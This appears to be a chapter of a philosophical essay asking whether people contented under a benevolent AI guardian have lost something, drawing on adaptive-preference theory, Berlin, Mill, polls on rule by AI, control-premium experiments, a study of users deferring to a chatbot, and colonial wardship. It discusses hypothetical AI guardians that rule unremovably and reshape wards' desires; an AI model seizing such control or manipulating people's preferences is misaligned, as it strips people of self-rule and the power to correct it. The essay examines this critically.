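In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. La Fontaine ended his version by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain. In *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter first published in 1983, the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable to challenge utilitarianism. He asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a just arrangement if those wants depend on what people expect to get. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the fox from the grapes because the fox thinks they are sour,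 even though the fox thinks so only because he is sure he will never eat them.

Elster calls a want like the fox's an adaptive preference. Wanting what he can't have is unpleasant, so the fox stops wanting the grapes without deciding to or noticing why. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which someone knows what she cannot have and deliberately trains herself to want what she can. A dancer who ruins her knee and sets out to love choreography, for example, will probably learn to value choreography more, whereas the fox devalues the grapes, often more than he needs to. Elster quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who remarked that the fox's attitude would be good Buddhism if he hadn't reached it through an illusion about the grapes.

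To tell whether Ruth is like the dancer or the fox, Elster suggests asking whether she was free to do otherwise. If someone can equally well do a thing or not do it, necessity cannot explain why she wants to do it. No ward can pass this test, because no ward can dismiss the guardian. But that doesn't show that all wards are foxes. John Locke imagined a man enjoying the company in a locked room, and this man may want to stay for good reasons.

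Elster also looks at what happens when the options change. Suppose a man prefers the village while he lives there, the city once he has moved, and the village again when he moves back. He seems to be adapting each time, because if the city had taught him something, he would normally still prefer it after moving back. Now suppose the guardian gave Ruth's council its powers back for five years. If her old passion returned, then faded when the guardian resumed control, her present ease would look like the fox's. If she still preferred dahlias after trying both gardening and governing, she would have learned something about herself. Status quo bias could produce the same reversals, which complicates the experiment.

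Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds Elster's line between adapting and planning hard to draw. Adaptation can't be wrong just because it is unconscious, since people hardly ever decide to become hungry or sleepy, and there is nothing wrong with their wanting food or bed. Colburn objects instead to "covert influence", where the person cannot be aware of the true explanation for their preference. The fox could not think "I find these grapes sour only because I can't reach them" and go on finding them sour. But Ruth might well say that she lost interest in car parks because she no longer decides anything about them, and stay just as cheerful. In that case Colburn would have no reason to object to her preference, though Elster still might.

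### Berlin's second thoughts

Isaiah Berlin ran into the same difficulty in defining freedom. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he treated a person as free to the extent that nobody stopped him from doing what he wanted. Critics pointed out that a slave could then become free by ceasing to want anything his master forbade. Berlin agreed, and in the introduction to *Four Essays on Liberty* (1969) he redefined freedom as depending on how many doors are open to someone, including doors he does not want to go through.

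Berlin's lecture already contained a good counterexample to his first definition. A man with a wounded leg can heal it, or he can cut it off and train himself to want nothing he would need it for. Berlin thought that a man who did the latter would free himself only from pain.

On the revised definition, Ruth is happier than she was during her two angry years but no freer. Pettit later extended the point, arguing that if a prisoner can't make himself free by coming to like his cell, he can't do it by charming the jailer into leaving the door open either, because both change someone's attitude without changing the jailer's power over him.

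Berlin thought freedom was one good among several, and that people sometimes reasonably give up part of it for security or happiness but should then admit the loss. Someone could accept all this and still think Ruth has gained more than she gave up.

### People who learn to want little

The economist Amartya Sen was concerned with people much poorer than these wards. He cites a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were generally worse off. Sen's explanation is that people with no prospect of improvement take pleasure in small things and limit their desires to what seems possible. A government that considered only satisfaction would therefore help the widowers rather than the widows.

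Doctors could have found out what was wrong with the widows by examining them. Tomas is in excellent health, and whether he lacks anything depends on whether a person needs a say in how his society is run, which a medical examination cannot settle.

Nussbaum tries to settle the question with her list of central capabilities. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who did not think of themselves as malnourished, or of their water as dirty, until a government programme taught them about both. They then began to demand clean water and electricity from local officials. Nussbaum distrusts a preference when it leads someone to accept less than the threshold of a central capability. Political participation is on her list, so she would distrust the preferences of all four wards on this point. But the dirty water was bad for the women whether or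 not they knew about it, while the wards' lack of a vote is bad for them only if Nussbaum's list is right. Her argument is therefore more a reason to treat the wards' contentment as irrelevant than to doubt it.

The philosopher Serene Khader also ties adaptive preferences to flourishing, but she is warier of telling people what they lack. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she counts a preference as adaptive if

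1. it is inconsistent with basic flourishing,
2. the person formed it in conditions that don't support basic flourishing, and
3. she might give it up if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

Khader keeps "basic flourishing" deliberately vague so that outsiders must work out its meaning with the people they hope to help. She had women in poor countries in mind, and her definition fits rich wards awkwardly. These wards eat well, have friends and can read anything they like. Unless basic flourishing includes self-rule, their preferences do not meet her first two conditions and so are not adaptive.

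The same review sets out three mistakes that Khader thinks outsiders make, all of them easy to make about wards. One is to take someone's choices for her considered preferences when she is only making the best of a bad situation. A ward who never asks for more say may have noticed that asking does nothing. Another is to overlook trade-offs that others have imposed. In Khader's example, a woman has unprotected sex with her husband, though she cares about the danger of HIV, because she could lose his income and her physical safety if she refused. A ward who is glad of the guardian because it cured her cancer may never have had the chance to take the cure without also accepting the guardian's rule.

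Khader also confuses difference with deprivation, and people who value politics risk making the same mistake when they pity Tomas. Monks and hermits have lived without politics for centuries, and so have many people who found it dull.

### In defence of adjusting

People often adapt to limits, and often they are right to. A man of thirty who realises that he will never play professional football may find that he loves coaching ten-year-olds. His preference depends on his first choice being unavailable, but nobody thinks he should ignore it. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adapted preferences are rational. Ordinary preferences give people some reason to act on them, and Bruckner sees no general ground for treating adapted ones differently. He would ask whether the person endorses the preference on reflection, and Ruth may well do so.

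Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, this can't be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. Suppose Ruth has a sister who was never interested in politics, even when she had a vote. Neither woman now minds having no say. If having no say is bad for people who don't mind it, then it is bad for both sisters, and Ruth's history isn't needed to explain why. If it isn't, we would need to explain why it should be bad for Ruth merely because she used to mind.

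Perhaps the cause of the adjustment matters after all. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that adaptive preferences lack autonomy when injustice has caused them. That separates the football coach, whom nobody has wronged, from a wife who has learned not to want a career because her husband would forbid it. The distinction is sensible, but it can't decide the case of the wards. Ruth's contentment would be suspect only if the handover was unjust, and her contentment was supposed to help us decide whether a good guardian does its wards an injustice.

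Another of Enoch's distinctions, between two values that people call autonomy, is more useful here. A person has non-alienation to the extent that her own deep commitments determine what happens in her life, and she has sovereignty when she has the last word. She can have the first without the second, as when a state enforces a policy that fits her values without asking her. The wards are not sovereign, and their contentment is no evidence that they are, though it may be decent evidence that they are not alienated.

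The worst thing about the idea of adaptive preferences may be that people use it to dismiss what others say about their own lives. Many disabled people say that their lives go well, and many doctors and philosophers have replied that these people are just making do. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that disability makes a person different but not worse off. As Liberal Currents' *Disability and Hermeneutical Injustice* explains, she compares it to being gay or a woman, which can also make life harder in some ways, largely because of stigma. She devotes a chapter to the importance of first-hand testimony, and warns that people who already believe disability is a tragedy can use the label "adaptive" to discount anyone who disagrees. They would not dismiss a woman who said she was glad to be a woman, though she too has adapted to something she didn't choose.

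In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) reaches a related conclusion by examining two theories of why adaptive preferences are bad. One holds that they lack autonomy, the other that they conflict with well-being. He argues that neither theory supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their own lives, so one has to look at particular people and preferences.

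Barnes's warning applies to anyone who would dismiss the testimony of all wards at once. Still, their testimony differs from that of disabled people. A wheelchair user usually has no person or institution that both benefits from her saying she is happy and can make her say it. Wards are testifying about a guardian that controls their schools and news, and could control their moods if it wished.

### Whose word to take

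Suppose a visitor tells Tomas, a ward who says he is content, that he only thinks he is. Tomas may fairly reply that the visitor, like his AI guardian, has decided what is good for him without consulting him. The visitor has also stopped answering what Tomas says and begun explaining why he says it, which is close to what Strawson called the objective attitude. Someone who objects to guardianship because it disregards what people think can hardly defend that objection by dismissing the wards' own views.

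But if we take the wards at their word, a guardian skilled enough to make people content with anything could justify anything. Berlin saw this danger in the contented slave, and he also saw the danger of dismissing what people say. His lecture describes rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want and feel free to ignore their actual wishes.

Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, offers a way between them. A preference can be a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, or a poor guide to just policy, and Begon calls it irrational only in the first case. So the visitor might tell Tomas that he may be right that his life is good, but that she doubts his not minding settles what he is owed. Democracies already treat people this way. Citizens who never vote keep the right to do so, and they don't take a polling card as an insult.

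The visitor could also talk it over with Tomas, as Khader recommends, and either might change the other's mind. The review points out that Khader has difficulty dealing with people who go through such a discussion and still don't want to flourish. Someone who thinks self-rule is essential to flourishing will have the same difficulty if Tomas listens politely and remains unmoved.

If Tomas only wants to be left out of politics, giving people the power to dismiss the guardian doesn't override his preference, because he can choose not to vote. If he wants *nobody* to have that power, his preference is also about other people's lives, so it counts for less than one about only his own. He could still fairly complain that if voters dismissed a guardian that was preventing most wars and cancers, he would have to live in the worse-run world too.

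### Deferring without being servile

Edwin's testimony seems to be better evidence than Tomas's because Edwin has considered the alternative, but people can reflect and still undervalue themselves. In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), Thomas Hill describes a wife "utterly devoted to serving her husband", who wears the clothes he likes, invites the guests he wants, and makes love whenever he is in the mood. She believes serving her family is her proper role, though she doesn't think women are less able than men. She is proud of doing it well and says nobody is trampling on her rights.

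Hill thinks the wife's mistake is about her moral status. She either doesn't understand that she has rights equal to her husband's or doesn't take them seriously, and he regards this as a failure to respect morality itself, which gave her those rights. He doesn't consider deference alone servile. For example, a man who acts meek in front of a racist employer to feed his children may know exactly what the employer owes him.

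So a good deal depends on Edwin's reasons. If he thinks his say counts for nothing because the guardian is so much cleverer, he resembles the wife in Hill's example, even if he is well read. If he instead thinks that he has as much right to a say as anyone ever had, but that people do better by not using that right, he is not servile, though he may be wrong.

An example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, which Colburn retells, makes it harder to trust reflection on its own. A woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband hates washing the dishes but wishes she didn't, because she believes a wife should obey gladly. Under a popular theory of autonomy, she governs herself when her considered wishes override her impulses, so she should train herself to like washing the dishes. Friedman thinks her reluctance is more truly hers than her wish to be rid of it, and most readers will agree.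 When she reflects, she judges by the standards her upbringing gave her. If Edwin sometimes feels annoyed with the guardian and has taught himself to suppress the feeling, it may deserve more attention than his year of argument.

### Desires made to order

In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), nurses let babies of the Delta caste crawl towards books and flowers, then frighten them with sirens and electric shocks. The Deltas will grow up to work in factories, and a love of nature would not keep the factories busy. Iris was treated more gently, but she too has feelings that suited someone else's plan.

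Huxley's citizens know about their conditioning. Students tour the nurseries, and adults can explain how they acquired their tastes and still keep them. Similarly, a guardian could tell Iris everything it had done to her, and she might thank it. These cases are a difficulty for Colburn's test, at least if covert influence is the only thing that can be wrong with a preference.

The novel also contains an experiment like the one with Ruth's council. The Controllers give Cyprus to 22,000 Alphas, the cleverest caste, and let them govern themselves. Within six years they are fighting a civil war, which kills 19,000 of them, and the survivors unanimously ask the Controllers to take over again. They have tried both arrangements and prefer being ruled, which is the kind of evidence a defender of guardianship wants. But the Controllers had bred and trained them for a world in which others did the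 dull jobs and someone else was in charge, so their failure to govern themselves is not very surprising.

In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers the reverse of Iris's situation, asking whether humans may create AIs that want only to serve humans. He assumes that the AIs matter morally and are roughly as intelligent as people, that serving makes them happy, that they never have to do anything immoral, and that they could leave whenever they liked. He argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy, in the sense of governing themselves, and gives two reasons.

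Bales's first reason concerns what the servants want. A servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and wants to cook because a human wants to eat, so its desires all depend on someone else's. Bales thinks this makes it worse off than the wife in Hill's example, who must have at least a few wishes of her own. His second reason concerns where the servants' desires came from. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is an easy-going one. The dean has Beth hypnotised until her mind matches Ann's in every way that matters. Ann still seems to run her own life and Beth doesn't, so the difference must lie in how they became who they are. Bales thinks an influence of this kind is illegitimate when it shows disrespect for the person's agency.

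Bales's point about dependent desires does not carry over to Iris. She wants to learn the cello and see Lisbon, and her guardian serves her interests instead of the other way round. Bales thinks it is acceptable to breed Labradors to enjoy fetching, partly because a Labrador has many other desires that don't depend on any human whim. This is mildly encouraging if Musk is right that people will be like Labradors to a superintelligence, though Bales adds that minds like ours probably call for more respect than a dog's.

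The point about origins fits Iris better. She is at ease with the guardian because it chose to make her so. Bales suspects that a creator can select a being's goals without impairing its autonomy, provided the creator has the being's flourishing in mind and leaves it substantial freedom to decide how to pursue that flourishing. The guardian can say that it had Iris's flourishing in mind and that she decides nearly everything for herself, but not that it left her free to make up her own mind about the guardian. Bales also suggests that making a servant happy about its servitude may be a further harm, because happiness is the wrong response to that situation. If he is right, Iris's contentment is part of what is wrong with her condition.

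Suppose that instead of altering a child, the guardian had selected the embryo least likely to resent it. It could then argue that the girl has no complaint, because she would never have existed if it had chosen a different embryo. Bales answers this kind of argument with a case from Gregory Kavka, in which a couple have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child may be better off than if it had never existed, but the couple still acted wrongly.

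The argument also applies to the guardian, if it has moral status. Its makers would have to build it to want what is good for people, and Bales thinks there is something wrong even with creating beings as "mere hammers in the hands of morality". If the guardian's love of its work excuses the humans who chose its desires, it is hard to see why Iris's contentment wouldn't excuse the guardian for choosing hers.

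### The four wards compared

| Question | Ruth, who adjusted | Tomas, born a ward | Iris, whom the AI shaped | Edwin, who reflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it sour grapes? (Elster) | Quite possibly | Possibly, though he had no earlier wish to lose | No, the guardian removed the wish | Unclear until he has lived with self-rule |
| Would knowing the cause undo it? (Colburn) | Probably not | Perhaps | Perhaps not, as with Huxley's citizens | Probably not |
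| Does it conflict with flourishing? (Nussbaum, Khader) | Only if flourishing includes self-rule | The same | The same | The same |
| Does the person endorse it on reflection? (Bruckner) | Probably | He has not tried | Yes, but the guardian saw to that | Yes |
| Does the person value an equal right to a say? (Hill) | She once did | He may not know he has one | Probably not | It depends on his reasons |
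| Did someone choose the desire for the person? (Bales) | No | In part, if schools taught it | Yes | In part, if schools taught it |

Asking whether wards flourish gives the same answer for everybody, so it can't explain why Iris's contentment seems so much less reassuring than Edwin's. The explanation is probably that hers is weaker evidence that nothing important has been taken from her. Suppose that 90 out of 100 people would be content under a guardian that had taken nothing important from them, and that 80 would be content under one that had. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely, and then learned that a ward was content, should think it about 53 per cent likely that she had lost nothing important. The figures are invented, but the closer together they are, the less anyone can learn from a ward's contentment. For Iris they are identical, because her guardian would have made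 her content in either case. This doesn't imply that she is irrational or that she doesn't enjoy her life.

Ruth's contentment counts for more than that, because she remembers self-rule and minded losing it, and the guardian did nothing to her mind. But it still doesn't count for a great deal, because people can get used to even very bad things in ten years. Edwin's reasons are the useful part of his testimony. Others can examine them for themselves, and if they are good, they would be just as good coming from a miserable ward.

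Tomas could direct the same suspicion at people who grow up in democracies. They learn at school that voting matters, and most of them go on believing it, so perhaps their attachment to self-rule is as much a product of circumstance as his indifference. He may be right. But voters who come to think they would be better off with a guardian can campaign for one, while Tomas could do nothing if he came to think he would be better off without his.

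## What people choose when comfort and control conflict

Nobody can yet interview a ward like Tomas, who was born under the guardian and sees nothing odd in it. But researchers can ask people who still run their own affairs whether they would like his life, and most Americans say they would refuse it. Researchers can also watch what people do when someone offers to make a decision for them, and those choices are less consistent.

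### Polls about a future that goes well

Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research of slightly more than 2,000 people, selected to represent American adults. The firm asked about the futures that AI companies hope for, rather than about catastrophes:

- 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions.
- 67 per cent took a negative view of a future run by AI.
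- 65 per cent opposed a world without work, 20 per cent welcomed it and 15 per cent were unsure.
- 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI.
- 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

In *Rule by AI*, Koenfucius (2026) reports that two-thirds of respondents rejected a life like that of well-cared-for "pet dogs", which is very close to being a contented ward. AI would handle almost all work and decide almost everything, leaving people with no material worries but little role or control.

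The dogs probably put some people off. But a majority also rejected the world run by superintelligent AI, and Koenfucius suggests that this AI was benevolent and prevented harm.

It is harder to know whether respondents believed the AI would be benevolent. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) reports the firm's earlier polls, in which 69 per cent of people thought that AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful and only 17 per cent thought it would be mostly beneficial. More people expected harm from such an AI than refused to live under one, so distrust alone could account for the refusals. If people refused because they expected harm, their answers don't show whether they would object to being the contented ward of an AI that never harmed them.

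The results also depend heavily on wording. In the same set of polls, 44 per cent of Americans were optimistic about the future development of AI and 41 per cent pessimistic, but only 18 per cent were optimistic and 39 per cent pessimistic about its long-term impact on society as a whole. Blue Rose Research, which recruits respondents through online panels, also tests which political videos win support for Democrats, so it has some professional interest in what alarms voters. Another firm might have asked different questions, though that is no reason to disbelieve Blue Rose's figures.

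At least one older survey points the other way. In 2021 IE University in Madrid asked people in eleven countries about replacing some of their national legislators with an AI, and 51 per cent of the Europeans were in favour. Support was 66 per cent in Spain and 75 per cent in China, while 69 per cent of British respondents and 60 per cent of Americans were against. Many of those in favour may simply have been fed up with politicians. The AI would also have shared power with elected members, who could presumably vote to remove it, so respondents could support the idea without wanting to be anyone's ward.

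People close to the technology seem more willing than the public to give up control. Williams cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handing control to AI, and that support is higher inside the AI companies. This is one observer's impression, but even half that figure would be surprising in a field that began out of worry about losing control of AI.

### Paying to keep a decision

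People can refuse a guardian in a poll without giving anything up. Economists have tried to find out what people will give up to keep making a decision themselves.

The best-known experiment is by Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz, in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). They had to separate wanting control for its own sake from wanting it only to get a better result. In their game, one player could keep a decision or delegate it to another. Whoever made the decision chose a project and how much costly effort to put into it, and more effort made the project more likely to succeed. The player who started with the decision stated the least effort she would accept from the other player before delegating. At that level, she was presumably indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it away.

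Keeping the decision and delegating it each amounted to a lottery with known prizes and odds. Later in the experiment, the same players put a cash value on those lotteries, with no decision attached. If they had cared only about results, they would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, they valued the delegation lottery 16.7 per cent more highly. This was like turning down a gamble worth 70 points for one worth 60 in order to keep the decision.

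*The Control Premium* (2014), by David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler, studied a situation a little more like guardianship. Participants could bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. They also estimated how likely each answer was to be right, which allowed the researchers to distinguish a wish for control from overconfidence. By their own estimates, participants should have bet on themselves 56 per cent of the time, but they did so 65 per cent of the time. The average participant gave up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings to stay in control. Some people therefore bet on themselves even when they thought their partner was more likely to be right, as a ward who insisted on deciding for herself would have to do.

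People who give up a seventh of a small prize to make one decision might give up far more to avoid losing control for life, or far less if keeping control meant going without a cure for their cancer. These figures are therefore not a reliable measure of the value of self-rule in the calculation about 25 million lives a year.

In *Freedom, Power and Interference* (2014), Claudia Neri and Hendrik Rommeswinkel describe an experiment designed to separate three possible reasons people pay for control: they enjoy choice, they enjoy power over others, or they don't want others to interfere in their own outcomes. The dislike of interference mattered most. If that is generally true, a guardian could not satisfy people just by giving them plenty of choices, because they would still mind that it could step in. But the other party in these experiments was a person. Kolodny thinks that only people can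 be one another's superiors, and someone who agrees with him could say that participants were resisting a rival and might feel differently about a machine.

A guardian could easily leave people some of what they want to keep. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of which everyday activities people would hand to AI, identifies an "experiential value of human involvement", the value people get from doing something themselves, apart from how well it turns out. According to the study, learning, creative work, communication and personal decisions can all have this value. A man who likes planning his own holidays does not want an AI to plan them, even if it would find a better hotel. A guardian that understood this would let him plan them, but he would still be its ward.

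### Plants and film nights

In 1976 the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin published a famous study of control among 91 residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. The home's administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for their own lives, including how they arranged their rooms and spent their time. Each could choose a plant to look after and decide which of two nights to see a film. On the other floor, he stressed how much the staff wanted to make residents happy. Nurses there handed out and watered the plants, and the staff decided which night each resident saw the film.

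Three weeks later, nurses' ratings had improved for 93 per cent of the residents given more responsibility and 21 per cent of the others. Eighteen months after the study, 7 of the 47 residents given more responsibility had died, compared with 13 of the 44 others.

The difference in deaths is weak evidence, though textbooks still cite it. Rodin and Langer published a correction in 1978 because they had miscalculated the statistical test. The correct calculation shows that chance alone would produce such a difference nearly one time in ten. The researchers had also assigned whole floors to each condition, so a better head nurse or a flu outbreak on one floor could have affected the results. And the residents with more responsibility got a rousing talk, a plant and a choice of film night together, so the study can't show how much the choice itself contributed.

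Richard Schulz ran a similar experiment, also published in 1976, in which students visited about forty residents of a retirement home. Some residents decided when the visits took place and how long they lasted. They did better than residents who were visited at random, but so did residents who had no say and were only told in advance when to expect a visit. A reliable guardian could easily give its wards that much warning. When Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents up after the visits had stopped, those who had controlled the visits or known when to expect them had declined sharply, and the others had not. With so few people this could be chance, but it suggests that losing control may hurt more than never having had it, in which case people alive when control passed to AI would have a harder time than their grandchildren.

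If Langer and Rodin were right, small choices are good for people, and a benevolent guardian should offer plenty of them. But the administrator in their study decided which choices residents had, and none of them could dismiss him. The residents who did well had more choices but were still under his care. So the study is evidence about welfare, and it doesn't show whether residents were owed more than he chose to give them.

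### Handing judgement to a chatbot

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports on a May 2026 survey of American adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. In the survey, 64 per cent thought AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, while 36 per cent thought it would free people to find more purpose. Yet 65 per cent had used a chatbot or similar system in the previous week, up from 52 per cent in early 2025. Among users, 39 per cent said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 22 per cent had felt manipulated.

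Krook thinks that people are all too eager to trade liberty for convenience. That is an argument rather than a measurement, but there is now some evidence about what users do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic. They used AI models to sort the conversations, without reading users' raw data, and looked for three things that could leave a person less in charge of her own life:

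- The chatbot might confirm false beliefs, such as a user's conviction that the police are stalking him.
- The user might hand over moral judgements, for example by asking whether her boyfriend is a bad person and accepting the answer.
- The user might hand over actions that express her values, for example by sending a break-up message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, confirming false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases of people handing over judgements or actions were rarer still, though each kind occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. The rate of moderate or severe cases of any kind was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1 per cent in software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

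A few users called the chatbot "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, and a few others asked it whether to shower or eat first. Most of these users were still not its wards, because they could close the window and ask a friend. This is less clear for people who told the chatbot they could not get through a day without it.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words and the conversation contained signs that this went against their values. Some of these users had sent messages the chatbot drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me". But the share was above average when users had come to believe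 something false, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

These ratings don't show that people like being managed. Users who rate conversations may be unusual, and they rate the whole conversation, so someone may have liked the sympathy and been indifferent to the instructions. Nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that asked what they wanted for themselves. The low ratings for regretted actions are partly a result of the method, since the researchers often identified those cases by looking for regret. Sharma and colleagues point out that deferring to someone is not always a problem, and that the ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

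People tell pollsters that they dislike giving up their judgement, but this dislike doesn't show in the ratings, where one would expect it. They may object to a ruler they could never remove but not to a helper they can switch off. Or they may object to guardianship in general but accept it gradually, through individual text messages. The second possibility is more worrying for anyone who hopes that public opposition will prevent a handover, because people could become wards without ever facing the question that Blue Rose Research asked.

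### Happy later, and right to refuse now

People are often bad at predicting how they will feel about a change in their lives. In 2005 Jason Riis and colleagues had 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people record their mood on handheld computers at random moments for a week. The patients were in about as good a mood as the healthy people, who had expected life on dialysis to be much worse. People who reject life as an AI's pet may be making the same mistake, so their refusal is poor evidence that wards would suffer. Status quo bias, which also affects surveys about the experience machine, would make that evidence look stronger than it is.

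But people can object to having a decision made for them, whether or not they expect to be unhappy with the result. In 1965 Liverpool's city council flooded the Welsh village of Capel Celyn to make a reservoir, although almost every Welsh member of parliament had opposed the plan. Suppose that all the villagers' grandchildren now live happily in the next town and would hate to farm. A villager who predicted that she'd be miserable anywhere else might have been wrong, but she would still have been right to say that the decision wasn't Liverpool's to make, because that complaint doesn't depend on how happy her grandchildren are. The council apologised in 2005, even though most people who grew up elsewhere because of the reservoir had presumably got used to it by then.

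The polls on handover don't distinguish these two kinds of refusal. A pollster could try to separate them by asking people who say no whether they would change their minds if they were certain that they and their descendants would be content. Those who still said no would be objecting to something other than unhappiness. They could be wrong about what they are owed, as majorities have been before, but a survey that found the wards content a century later would not show that they were wrong.

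## Whether real superiority entitles a guardian to rule

Colonial governments often claimed that the peoples they ruled were unfit to run their own affairs, and sometimes called them wards. That claim was false, but a superintelligence really would be more capable than its wards. Anyone who compares its guardianship to colonial rule therefore has to explain what was wrong with colonial rule besides the false claim and the plunder.

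### Peoples as wards

By 1830 the Cherokee had their own courts and schools, and a constitution modelled largely on that of the United States. Georgia had nonetheless passed laws that divided their territory among its counties and annulled Cherokee law. The Cherokee sued, and in *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831) Chief Justice John Marshall held that they were not a foreign state, so the U.S. Supreme Court could not hear the case. He wrote that they were in "a state of pupilage" and that their relation to the United States was like that of a ward to his guardian. The United States did little for them as a guardian. The president had already told the Cherokee that he had no power to protect them from Georgia's laws, and in 1838 federal troops drove most of them from their homes, and thousands died.

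In their suit, the Cherokee said they were willing to be compared with their white neighbours as farmers and Christians. They would probably have done well, but the wards of a superintelligence could not defend themselves by inviting comparison with their guardian.

John Stuart Mill, who worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years, thought that some peoples did need a guardian. In *On Liberty* he says that nobody may coerce a person for her own good, but he applies this only to people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children and whole societies he considered immature. He thought despotism over "barbarians" was legitimate if it aimed at their improvement and achieved it, but only until they could improve through conviction or persuasion. Mill used this test in an offensive way, but it implies that a contented ward who can follow an argument should not be ruled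 for her own good, even by a much wiser guardian.

After the First World War, the League of Nations required some colonial powers to rule in the interest of the local population. *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (Stilz, 2015) recounts that a commission collected annual reports from these powers and publicised abuses, though many of its members were former colonial administrators. The UN General Assembly (1960) rejected this kind of tutelage in Resolution 1514, which declares that a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence."

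The resolution calls for the immediate transfer of all powers without conditions, which covers peoples who really were unprepared. The Assembly was therefore not objecting only to insincere excuses, though the word "pretext" might suggest that. The transfer was to follow the peoples' freely expressed will, so a people could presumably choose to stay dependent. Tomas, who was born a ward and sees nothing odd in it, might vote to remain one, but his guardian has never held such a vote.

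### Mill's superhuman despot

In *Considerations on Representative Government*, published two years after *On Liberty*, Mill attacks the old saying that a good despot, if one could be guaranteed, would be the best ruler. He points out that such a despot would have to know what was happening in every office in every district, with only twenty-four hours in a day. He then sets this difficulty aside and imagines "one man of superhuman mental activity" managing all the affairs of a passive people.

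Mill objects to even a good despotism because of what it would do to the people. He argues that few of them would bother to think about public questions if their thoughts could have no effect, and that people with nothing to do for their country would stop caring about it. In an advanced society, he considers a good despotism more harmful than a bad one, because it leaves people too passive to resist the next ruler. He says the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for Tiberius. A permanent guardian has no successor, so this last danger would not arise, but its wards might still stop thinking about public questions and caring about their country.

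A clever despot could try to keep his subjects lively by allowing a free press, local self-government and elected councils. Mill thought the majority would still oppose him sooner or later, and he would then have to give way and become a constitutional king, or fight his people and eventually lose. A superintelligence would not have to do either, since it could ignore a hostile majority for ever. Its wards might be very free in practice, but only, as Mill puts it, "on sufferance".

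Mill also predicted that any real education makes people demand control of their own actions. Edwin, the ward who studied the case against the guardian and decided in its favour, would be a counterexample. Mill's objection therefore rests partly on predictions, and a guardian that kept its wards curious and public-spirited would answer much of it.

### Would a good empire have been wrong?

In *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism*, Agrawal and Buchanan (2025) argue that colonisers' most basic wrong was to regard the colonised as incapable of managing their own affairs, like minors or mentally incompetent adults. They think this belief made it easier to exploit and humiliate people. A superintelligence could avoid this mistake if it believed, correctly, that its wards can manage their own affairs, though less well than it does.

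Weltman (2026) argues in *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* that some colonisers did terrible things without thinking of the people they colonised as children. One of France's pretexts for invading Algeria was that the ruler of Algiers had hit the French consul, which would hardly have been an insult if the French had thought of him as a child. In Korea, the Japanese colonial government clashed with Japanese settlers because it treated Koreans as potential citizens. If Weltman is right, correcting colonisers' beliefs would not have been enough. But these regimes also exploited or humiliated people, so they don't show what would be wrong with a ruler who did neither, like the contented ward's guardian. Weltman has argued elsewhere that some imaginable kinds of colonialism would not be wrong at all.

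Stilz tries to isolate what would be wrong with foreign rule even if it were just. She imagines that in 2011 France had overthrown Muammar Gaddafi, annexed Libya, governed it justly and given every Libyan the same vote as a Parisian. Nobody's basic rights would be at risk, and each Libyan's vote would count for about as much as a German's does in Germany. Stilz thinks the Libyans could still object, because people are "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" of the benefits. She compares this to a dean at her university overruling her department's hiring choice. She would feel disrespected even if he appointed the candidate she had wanted.

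In her view, a state may rule a population if it protects their basic rights and most of them willingly affirm their political life together. She does not always require full democracy, but people must be free to form and express dissenting opinions, and affirmation that comes from fear or indoctrination doesn't count. Iris's contentment doesn't count either, because her guardian altered her so that she would never resent it.

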